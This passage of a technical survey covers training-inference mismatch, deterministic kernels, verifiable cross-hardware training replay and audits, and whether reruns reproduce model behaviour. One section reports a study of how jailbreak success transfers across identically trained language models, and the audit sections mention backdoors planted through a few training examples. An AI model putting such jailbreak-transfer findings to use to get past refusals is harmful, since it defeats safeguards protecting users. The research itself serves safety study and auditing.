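Tests with VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine exactly, support both conclusions. With ordinary vLLM and no correction, a 30-billion-weight model's score on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With VeXact, the score reached 0.534. In a smaller model, a carefully chosen combination of corrections came close to VeXact's results, but the researchers needed the VeXact run to judge which combination worked.

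Shorter experiments have given conflicting results on whether exact agreement also improves learning. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports higher rewards over 100 steps, but training was 2.4 times slower. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports no meaningful improvement over 50 steps. Fifty steps may be too few, since the collapses described above came much later.

Corrections also leave the two engines different. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that training then improves the model as the training engine computes it, while users get the inference engine's version. The paper reduces the mismatch by using FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, in both engines.

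In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can also change which experts, or parts of the network, process a token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a fix called Rollout Routing Replay, which records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training.

Outdated weights are another cause of mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this from rounding by computing a third probability, $p_{\text{old}}$, with the training engine and the weights that generated the token:

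$$\log\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{sample}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{sample}}}$$

The first term on the right measures how far training has moved since the model generated the token, and the second measures the difference between the engines. In their tests, the second stayed roughly constant while the first grew, and the two needed different corrections. One method reached 46.5% accuracy, matching on-policy accuracy, when the inference engine used a less precise number format, but only 12.2% when the engine's weights were out of date.

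Computing $p_{\text{old}}$ requires the old weights, but a system may have discarded them by the time a rollout arrives (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*). The system can keep snapshots of the weights, run a separate model to compute the old probabilities, or pause generation before each update and compute them while the weights are still loaded. Pausing avoids storing old weights, but a later replay then has to reconstruct them.

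### One order of addition for any number of GPUs

Even with batch-invariant kernels, the training and inference engines can still disagree if they divide the model differently. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer. In some layers, each GPU computes whole sums, so the order of addition stays the same. In other layers, each GPU computes part of every sum and the GPUs then combine their partial totals, so the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs. Inference engines often use several GPUs this way, while the training engine may compute each sum on one.

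Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this with tree-based invariant kernels, which always add in pairs. For eight partial products, the order is

$$\big((a+b)+(c+d)\big)+\big((e+f)+(g+h)\big)$$

One GPU can do all of this. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets, and with four, each computes one pair. The GPUs then combine their results in the tree's order. The additions are the same however many GPUs share them. The basic method needs the number of GPUs to be a power of two.

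Zhang and colleagues tested four models, using up to 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On one set of competition mathematics problems, with ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 12 different outputs per problem across the 12 combinations. With batch-invariant kernels, the average was 7.87. When tree-based kernels were added, every model produced one output per problem, and the measured probabilities were identical. Together, the two kinds of kernel made inference 22% to 63% slower.

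They also trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with four GPUs for generation. By the end of training, it solved 73% of test problems with tree-based kernels, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. But the test had only 64 problems, so the gap between 73% and 68% is about three problems. The evidence for bitwise agreement is much stronger than the evidence for better learning.

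Jiang extends the fixed tree to other ways of dividing a model, including mixture-of-experts models whose experts are on different GPUs. In his test on eight GPUs, the average training step took 25% longer, at 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225.

### Repeating a whole run

A second run may differ from the first even when the engines agree, because arrival order or the backward pass can still vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent runs with Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. Deterministic inference alone made only the first iterations match. The full match also required deterministic attention gradients, deterministic PyTorch operations and a fixed method of combining results across GPUs.

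verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, offers a full-determinism mode. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, last updated in June 2026, list what it requires:

- The training engine uses deterministic operations and turns off the timing tests that choose between kernels.
- Every process starts with the same seed for Python's hash function, which can affect the order in which a program handles data.
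- vLLM uses batch-invariant kernels and resets the random generator for each request.
- Each request has a fixed priority and goes to the same copy of the model in every run. Each copy uses a different seed, so a request sent to another copy could receive a different answer.
- The reward model, which scores the answers, processes one request at a time, because its interface in vLLM doesn't support batch invariance.

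The mode usually reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, and much more with a reward model. Hu and colleagues recommend it for debugging, checking code changes and research, but not for ordinary production training. If an operation has no deterministic version, verl prints a warning and continues, so a run can finish in this mode without being fully deterministic. The example test compares only reward curves, over five training steps of a model with 0.5 billion weights.

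The mode works only when the model answers each prompt in a single turn. If the model calls tools during a rollout, the calls take different amounts of time in each run, so requests reach vLLM in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this variation unavoidable in training with tool calls. Stored rollouts avoid the problem because the trainer can process them in their recorded order.

### Models that keep learning in use

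A model that keeps learning from its users has no final version. Suppose a company updates an assistant every night from the day's conversations, and someone asks in June why it gave a certain answer on 3 March. The company first needs the weights that were in use that day. If it didn't keep a copy, it has to start from an earlier checkpoint, perhaps from 1 March, and repeat the updates in order until it reaches the 3 March version. This requires the conversations and ratings used in each update, as well as everything that any training replay needs.

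Exact replay requires the data for every update after the starting checkpoint. If a user deletes a conversation from 2 March and the company keeps no copy, it can't recompute the exact weights for 3 March or any later date before the next saved checkpoint. Repeating the update without that conversation would produce a different model.

Saving the weights every night makes the company less dependent on replay. For the 30-billion-weight model above, a year of nightly copies would take about 22 terabytes, which a large company could easily store. Saving every update would take far more space if the system updates every few minutes. Saved weights let investigators test the model as it was on a given date, but if the conversations are gone, they can't replay the updates to find out which ones changed its behaviour.

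## Replaying a training run on different hardware

A company that replays its own updates can use the machines that made them, but an outside auditor usually has to get the same bits on different hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares this task with reproducible builds in free software. Projects such as Debian try to ensure that anyone who compiles the published source code with the declared tools gets the same program, bit for bit. If the official copy differs, someone may have tampered with the computer that built it. Hatta wants a similar check for AI models, but notes that deterministic settings generally don't make a CPU and a GPU produce identical results.

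The same training run can give different results on different types of GPU, even from the same maker. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software version and deterministic settings. Its accuracy was 89.9% on one type, 90.2% on another and 90.7% on the third. Repeated runs on any one type gave identical results.

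### Where processors disagree

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn describe four main causes of these differences. Gensyn's RepOps library provides mathematical operations that give the same bits on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs.

**Reduction order** varies even on a single machine, and more between machines. A GPU may split a sum among thousands of units, while a CPU may add the terms in sequence. RepOps uses the same order on all hardware, even where another would be faster.

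**Fused multiply-add** is an instruction that computes $a \times b + c$ and rounds once. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits computes $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$. The exact product is 1.0201, so the fused instruction gives 0.0001. Separate instructions first round the product to 1.02 and then give 0. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, fuse different operations for different processors, so RepOps never fuses them.

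**Subnormal numbers** are the numbers closest to zero, which a format stores with fewer digits than usual. In FP32 they are smaller in magnitude than about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Processing them is slow, so some chips replace them with zero. Apple's GPUs do this, while CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. Since RepOps can't make Apple's GPUs keep them, it replaces them with zero on every machine.

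**Random number generators** produce different sequences from the same seed on different makes of chip. They can also differ between chips from the same maker, because a GPU divides the generation of a long list among its units. Srivastava and her co-authors found that five Nvidia GPUs produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers, but at 40,961 the list from one older model began to differ from the others. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on how many units share the work or which numbers they have already generated.

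Smaller differences can also stop a replay from matching the original run. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the rules for floating-point arithmetic don't require exact rounding for functions such as exponentials, so two mathematics libraries can return different last digits. For division, Donaghy and colleagues found that an ordinary processor rounds the true quotient, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. The results can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two, so their training program multiplies by the same stored reciprocal on every machine.

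### Logging how the trainer rounded

The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) lets the trainer and auditor add numbers in different orders. Both compute each layer in a 64-bit format and then round the result to 32 bits. Their GPUs' results first differ in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes the differences.

Rounding fails to make the two results match when they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that both parties round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU computes 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the auditor's computes 2.5001, which rounds to 3. The trainer can prevent this mismatch by logging "down" for that value. The auditor then also rounds down and gets 2.

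Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.9999, it rounds up to 3. If the auditor's GPU computes 3.0001, it would also round to 3, but copying "up" would give 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from a whole number, and logs "ignore" for the rest.

With this log, Srivastava and her co-authors obtained identical weights on every pair of their three GPUs, both when training ResNet-50 and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. GPT-2 needed about 20 megabytes of log per training step, and each step took 11 seconds instead of 8. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer had to log the rest because it couldn't predict which entries a different GPU would need.

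Once honest runs match exactly, two parties whose final weights differ can find where someone departed from the agreed training. Both store hashes of the weights at regular intervals, then use binary search to find the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

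This method requires the trainer to train in a slower format, modify every layer and store the log before anyone raises a complaint. It is also unclear how well the method would scale to larger models, since the log grows with the number of intermediate results.

### Using the same operations everywhere

RepOps removes the need for a rounding log. Gensyn introduced it in *Verde* (2025), a system for settling disputes about machine-learning computations. The trainer must build the training program from RepOps operations, which the auditor then runs on different hardware. Microsoft's open-source RepDL library takes a similar approach, fixing the order of operations and correctly rounding basic functions.

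Fixing the order can leave much of a GPU idle. *Verde* reports an overhead of around 200% for small matrix multiplications and of 300% for training DistilBERT, a small language model, on some hardware. At that stage, RepOps worked with only one GPU at each end and required chips that follow a common standard for floating-point arithmetic, which ruled out some fast 16-bit operations.

Integer arithmetic is another way to get the same result on different hardware. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the totals fit in the format. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* uses integer arithmetic for inference and reports bit-identical results across hardware on real models, including a large mixture-of-experts model. Training appears to be harder to convert. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found that integer arithmetic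 had overflow and range problems in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and used deterministic floating-point arithmetic instead.

### Imitating the original GPU

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original run unchanged and reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on the auditor's computer. Nvidia's GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called Tensor Cores, and Nvidia doesn't publish every detail of how these circuits add and round. Badash and colleagues worked out the details by feeding in carefully chosen numbers and examining the results.

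One of their tests finds the order in which a Tensor Core adds numbers. The operation they studied adds sixteen products to a running total. The researchers set some of these numbers to large values that cancel exactly and the rest to tiny values. The tiny values stay intact if the circuit adds the large ones separately, but lose digits if it adds them all together. The researchers tried every possible group and found that Nvidia's Ampere GPUs add the running total and the first eight products, then add the last eight to the result. The newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen products and the running total at once.

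So two GPUs can get different answers from the same instruction. Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is $2^{-28}$, and the rest are zero. Under the rules that Badash and colleagues recovered, an Ampere GPU gets 0 from the first group and then adds $2^{-28}$, which gives the right answer. A Hopper GPU lines up all the products with the largest one and cuts off digits far below it, including the whole of $2^{-28}$, so it returns 0. A deterministic software setting can't remove this difference, because the order of addition is built into the chip.

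Other tests showed that Ampere keeps 24 binary digits during these sums and Hopper keeps 25. Both cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. Badash and colleagues put all these rules into a program for ordinary processors, and its results matched the GPU's exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

The program took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the number format and the GPU design. A GPU that performs 500 trillion operations per second would need less than a third of a millisecond. An auditor could use the program to check a few selected multiplications, but it is too slow to repeat a long training run.

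Badash and colleagues say that the auditor needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. This is true of the basic operation they tested, but to replay a whole model, the auditor would probably also need to know which kernels ran and with what settings. A large matrix multiplication combines many of these small operations in an order that depends on the kernel. Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work.

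### How OPEN-1B makes a cluster's work repeatable

With OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-weight language model released in September 2026, Gensyn extended the RepOps approach to a full pretraining run on a cluster. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs in six machines. Gensyn also released a program that replays any step on a single Nvidia GPU, Apple chip or ordinary processor.

The replay has to use the same text as the cluster. Ordinary data loaders can change the order of the data when the number of workers changes, so Donaghy and colleagues define the whole sequence before dividing it among GPUs. Three sets of seeded random choices determine the source of each document (such as web pages or code), the order of the files within a source, and the order of the documents within a file. The loader joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With $R$ GPUs,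 window $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. Window 60 therefore contains the same text whether it goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 GPUs or to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8.

To resume partway through, the loader needs a small record of its position: the number of documents and full passes completed for each source, the state of the generator that chooses sources, and any text left over from the last window.

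The gradients also have to come together in a fixed order. In the main phase of training, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches per step, so the cluster had to combine 288 gradients. Standard communication software chooses an order that depends on the layout of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues found that a single device could reproduce one of these sums to about one part in $10^{11}$, but not exactly. They replaced the standard method with three levels of fixed sums:

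1. Each GPU adds the gradients from its six batches in order.
2. Each node adds the totals from its eight GPUs, from the first to the last.
3. The nodes combine their totals in pairs. If the totals are $n_1$ to $n_6$, the order is

$$\big((n_1+n_2)+(n_3+n_4)\big)+(n_5+n_6)$$

A single device can do the same additions one after another. It computes the six gradients that belonged to the first GPU, then those of the second, and so on. When it has finished the eight GPUs of one node, it stores that node's total and moves to the next node. It combines each pair of totals as soon as both are ready, so it never has to hold all six node totals at once. After the last GPU's share, it applies the optimizer to get the new weights. The replay program needs the original number of nodes and GPUs because they determine how these additions are grouped, though they don't affect the data order.

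### Checkpoints, hashes and the work of an audit

During training, the cluster computed hashes of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. An auditor can replay a step, compute its hashes and compare them with the originals. Hashes are tiny, so Gensyn could publish them for every step, but it published full checkpoints only every 100 steps. As with Pythia, a replay has to start from the last checkpoint before the chosen step.

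Donaghy and colleagues give no timings for these single-device replays, but the training speeds they report allow a rough estimate. One node with eight GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second without computing hashes. At an eighth of that speed, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step in the main phase and about 2.4 years for the whole run. A laptop would take much longer.

They therefore propose to divide the audit among many people. The separate checks cover the whole run if auditors together replay every interval between checkpoints and each interval ends in the state from which the next one starts. A developer could in principle add a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, with only a few training examples, so an audit that skipped the interval containing them could miss it.

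The evidence that the system works comes mainly from the people who built it. Gensyn wrote RepOps, trained the model and supplied the audit program. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and after each restart the researchers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous segment. This check is useful, but it took place on the training cluster, so it provides little evidence about other processors. Results from independent auditors using several makes of chip would be stronger evidence. Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors may depend on Gensyn's software to check the company's claims.

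### What OPEN-1B paid for reproducibility

OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. To measure how much reproducibility slowed training, Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of the same design with ordinary PyTorch, compiled for speed, and compared how many tokens the two runs processed per second.

| Method | One node | Six nodes |
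|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, bfloat16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bfloat16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, int8, no hashes | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, int8, hashes at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The paper's main estimate is that reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with optimized PyTorch. This comes from the six-node comparison without hashes, where PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast as RepOps. On one node, it was 6.8 times as fast. The gap was smaller on six nodes because the network between them was slow, which slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. With a faster network, the six-node gap would probably be closer to the one-node figure.

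The estimate also compares different number formats, because the RepOps version did most of its matrix multiplications in int8 (8-bit whole numbers) while PyTorch used bfloat16. When both used bfloat16, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as RepOps on one node and 8.8 times as fast on six. Int8 recovered some of the lost speed, but it could also have sped up training without RepOps.

Hashing takes additional time, which Donaghy and colleagues count separately because the run would have been reproducible without it. It took about 6 seconds per step regardless of the number of nodes, which was 4.9% of the running time on one node and 21.4% on six, where the rest of the step was faster. On six nodes, PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as the reproducible run with hashing included. At its measured speed, PyTorch could have processed all 400 billion tokens in about four days. The hashing ran on the nodes'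 CPUs, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the added time by moving it to the GPUs.

The int8 format also affected training. A PyTorch model trained in bfloat16 on the same sequence of batches ended with a loss that differed from OPEN-1B's by about 0.2. In an earlier version of the run, the method for choosing the 8-bit scale became unstable after about 2,000 steps. Rounding up or down at random is the usual remedy, but it would have required a reproducible random generator inside the optimizer. Donaghy and colleagues instead recalculated the scale from the weights at every step, which added about 2% to the step time.

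These overheads may shrink as the software improves. *CertiSum* (2026) claims to make training in MXFP4 bitwise identical across platforms and ways of dividing a model. MXFP4 is a 4-bit format that could make training faster still.

### A cheaper replay on matching hardware

Replay takes far fewer resources when the auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. Xia, Xu and Wang designed REPLAYAUDIT for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the agreed work. REPLAYAUDIT uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the checkpoints needed for a replay are small.

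The company stores a hash for every step and a full checkpoint of the training state every few steps. After training, it seals the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the record is sealed, because a company that knew the choice in advance could do only those steps properly. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and replays training from there to that step.

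Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run of a model with 7 billion weights. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor chose ten steps at random. The first seven passed. The eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded update size was 0 and the replay produced about 0.085, and the audit stopped there. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

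Sampling can easily miss a rare fault. If $k$ of $N$ steps would fail a check and the auditor chooses $s$ steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Checking 10 random steps in a run of 200 gives a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and about a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues try to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes more often. In their tests, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% when the planted fault was a learning rate four times too high, but increased it by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, which didn't stand out in the record. They used the known positions of the faults to decide how many steps to check, so a real auditor couldn't count on the same savings.

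To test whether replay was exact, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Every step matched bit for bit. With passages of 512 tokens, deterministic training added about 9% to 11% to the time per step in these runs, and 13% in a separate benchmark on the 7-billion-weight model. In the benchmark, the total overhead rose to 26% at 1,024 tokens and 50% at 2,048. Nearly all of it came from deterministic kernels. Computing the hashes and saving the records added less than 1%.

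An overhead of 9% to 13% looks far better than a fivefold slowdown, but the two figures measure different things.

| | OPEN-1B | REPLAYAUDIT |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the replay | Several makes of processor | Same type of GPU and same software |
| Training | All weights, from the beginning | Small added weights on an existing model |
| Passage length | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens for the lowest figures |
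| Ordinary version | Compiled PyTorch in bfloat16 | Standard bfloat16 kernels |
| Reproducible version | RepOps, mostly in int8 | Deterministic bfloat16 kernels |

The hardware requirement probably accounts for much of the gap. REPLAYAUDIT can use a GPU's fast matrix circuits, with whatever order of addition is built into them, because the auditor's GPU has the same circuits. RepOps has to use operations that every supported processor can reproduce. But passage length alone changes REPLAYAUDIT's overhead almost fourfold, and the choice of number format nearly doubles the speed of RepOps. Neither paper includes the test that would isolate the slowdown from supporting different processors, which is to train one model in one number format on the same GPUs, first with ordinary deterministic kernels and then with RepOps.

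## How much of a model's behaviour survives a rerun from the same seed

An exact replay either slows training considerably or needs the same type of hardware as the original run. A same-seed rerun is easier because it repeats only the initial weights and the data order, and does not control rounding. The new weights end up far from the original ones, but this may not matter to a researcher studying a behaviour, as long as the new model behaves the same way.

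### Similar scores, different behaviour

Studies that changed the seed give some reason for doubt. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier varied. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of its examples on average.

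The models differed far more on sentence pairs that use the same words in a different order. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model can do well on the standard test with a shortcut, such as answering "implied" whenever the second sentence repeats words from the first, so the training data did little to steer models towards learning the grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the models that relied on this shortcut and those that used grammar in separate low-loss regions.

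D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 from 50 sets of random initial weights. Accuracy across the 50 models had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings all correlated with human ones at 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

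Two groups then released sets of pretraining runs so that others could study this variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, published 25 runs of BERT. In PolyPythias, EleutherAI provided ten seeds for each of five small Pythia models. Accuracy was similar across the ten seeds, but the models often chose different answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

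$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. PolyPythias nevertheless emphasises how stable training was, because accuracy improved at about the same steps in nearly every run. This is consistent with the low kappa, since two models can learn at the same pace and still get different questions right.

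All these studies changed the seed. Summers and Dinneen, and also Zhuang and colleagues, found that image classifiers trained from the same seed disagreed almost as much as those trained from different seeds. But a language model's learned refusals might be more robust than an image classifier's predictions.

### Testing which prompts a model refuses

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data produces a model with the same weaknesses.

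They took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs that covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with particular sources and filtering. For each recipe, they used three models with 1 billion weights each, pretrained from different seeds. The seed set both the initial weights and the data order. Post-training is the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it includes examples of refusals. They post-trained every base model twice on the same examples, in a different order each time, which made 150 models in all.

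Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a separate model, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's compliance rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals. The researchers compared two models by correlating their compliance rates across all the prompts. The correlation is high if the same prompts tend to succeed on both models.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model complies with a prompt half the time in the long run, a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore not have a correlation of 1. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues divided the measured correlation $r$ by a term for the reliability $\rho$ of each list:

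$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

To estimate a model's reliability, they computed one list of rates from its odd-numbered answers and another from its even-numbered ones. If the correlation between the lists is $h$, the reliability of all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$. For example, an $h$ of 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945. If both models have that reliability, dividing by it corrects a measured correlation of 0.930 to 0.984, and one of 0.767 to 0.812. A corrected value of 1 means that two models agree with each other as closely as each agrees with itself.

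Across the 25 recipes, models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in post-training had an average corrected correlation of 0.984. The average fell to 0.811 for models from different pretraining seeds, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data recipe differed too. The order was the same in every recipe. Data had more influence on how often a model complied overall, with the recipe accounting for 49% of the variation in average compliance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

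### Repeating one pretraining run

Comparing models trained from different seeds can't show whether the seed determines which jailbreaks succeed, so Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one base model from their main recipe twice, using its original seed. Each run took about 745 GPU-hours. They left the usual nondeterministic GPU operations on. After post-training, they compared the new models with the originals and with each other.

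| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run and the post-training seed | 0.9999 | 0.9988 to 1.0012 |
| One pretraining run | 0.985 | 0.983 to 0.987 |
| The pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 | 0.835 to 0.853 |
| The data recipe only | 0.814 | 0.801 to 0.825 |

Sharing one pretraining run instead of only the data recipe raised the correlation from 0.814 to 0.985. Repeating the seed produced only about 18% of that increase. At the end of training, the reruns' weights were also about 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a model from a different seed were.

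The top row of the table comes from a shorter rerun that repeated only the post-training of twelve models. The researchers used the same base models and post-training seeds but divided part of the work among the GPUs differently. The weights were not bitwise identical, but the compliance rates matched as closely as the method could measure. An approximate replay can therefore be good enough if it starts late in training. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes have their largest effect near the start of training.

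### Checking the weights and the data order

The comparison would mean little if the reruns had used a different seed. DataDecide did not release its settings file, so Chang and colleagues had to rebuild the settings from its code. All 99 blocks of initial weights in their reruns matched the released ones exactly, while in tests with other seeds only the blocks that always start at 1 matched.

Checking the data order was harder. The researchers relied on models predicting recently seen text better, as the Pythia provenance test does. They tested DataDecide's released models with 150 million weights on the 50 batches before step 1,250. Each model's loss was about 0.30 lower on batches from the order rebuilt for its seed than on batches from any other order. The larger model's rerun used a data order with the same hash as the order for the matching smaller model.

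The researchers could not match the original GPUs or the exact software versions. If these caused the difference, the two reruns, which shared hardware and software, should have resembled each other much more than they resembled the original. Their correlation with each other was 0.851, compared with 0.839 and 0.842 with the original, and the researchers could not distinguish this small gap from chance.

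Their earlier attempt to rebuild a model with 150 million weights had failed its 1% test, and their plan required them to stop and find the cause before training a larger model. They trained a second copy for 7,500 steps, and it differed from their first copy at least as much as the first differed from the released run. This suggests that ordinary GPU variation caused the failure, but they had not planned this comparison in advance.

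The two reruns of the larger model averaged 58.1% and 57.8% on ten benchmarks, while the three released runs from that recipe averaged 57.9%. An auditor who looked only at these scores would probably have accepted either rerun as a copy of the original.

Two partial reruns tested the initial weights and the data order separately. One combined the initial weights of the first base model with the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Sharing either one alone had no measurable effect. A small effect is possible, because results varied considerably from one pair of base models to another and the experiment included only four.

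### How much the run determines

In these experiments, most of the pattern of refusals came from the particular run rather than from the seed and the data order. A rerun still resembles the original model to some extent. Even two models trained on different data had a correlation of 0.779, because some requests and wordings are more likely to succeed on almost any model. The researchers removed these general effects statistically on 1,212 prompts that combined 300 requests with 91 wordings. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so the general effects had hidden much of the difference between runs.

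The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another seed, which is close enough for showing that this kind of model has a weakness. Individual prompts are less dependable. Of the prompts that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model, 75.0% did so on a model from the same pretraining run, compared with 60.9% on one from another seed. The most effective of the 91 wordings stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs of models that shared a run and in 27% of pairs that shared only a recipe.

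The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took a model post-trained with one seed and looked for its closest match among the models post-trained with the other. They found the right run all 75 times. With only 50 random prompts, they still did so 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model in only 24 of 50 attempts.

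There are several reasons not to generalise too far from the rerun result:

- It rests on two full reruns of one model with 1 billion weights. The researchers also compared different seeds in models with 150 and 300 million weights and found similar gaps, but they did not test the refusals of same-seed reruns at those sizes. Larger models may behave differently.
- All the models come from one family and had similar post-training. Changing the safety data made little difference on one recipe.
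- Refusal is only one kind of behaviour, and the small advantage of sharing a seed did not extend to harmless prompts. On those, same-seed reruns had a correlation of 0.819, lower than the 0.851 for different seeds.
- WildGuard often labelled refusals as compliance. It put average compliance at 52.8%, while a correction based on human labels gave 27.8%. Two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers by hand and still found closer agreement between models from one pretraining run, but this check did not include the reruns.

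Behaviours that the training data leaves open, like the choice between grammar and a shortcut in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, are probably the most likely to change in a rerun. A fact that nearly every relevant training document supports, such as the capital of France, would presumably survive much more reliably.

### One exact run or several sampled runs

Some respond to this variation by trying to make one run exactly repeatable, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B. Others accept that runs differ and report several of them as a sample. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, trained each of their three small models from three seeds. They check whether an effect has the same direction in all three seeds, and do not claim bit-for-bit reproducibility because some GPU operations are nondeterministic. This is weak evidence for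 any single comparison, because all three seeds would agree a quarter of the time even if neither model were better.

The argument for sampling is that most research is about training methods and not about one model. Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an artifact, meaning one trained model, and the procedure that produced it. A test of one artifact can't show how much of the result belongs to the procedure. To estimate the procedure's average score and its uncertainty, they use a method called the Multi-Bootstrap:

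1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, so that one model may appear twice and another not at all.
2. Draw a set of test questions in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of those models on those questions.
4. Repeat this many times and see how much the average varies.

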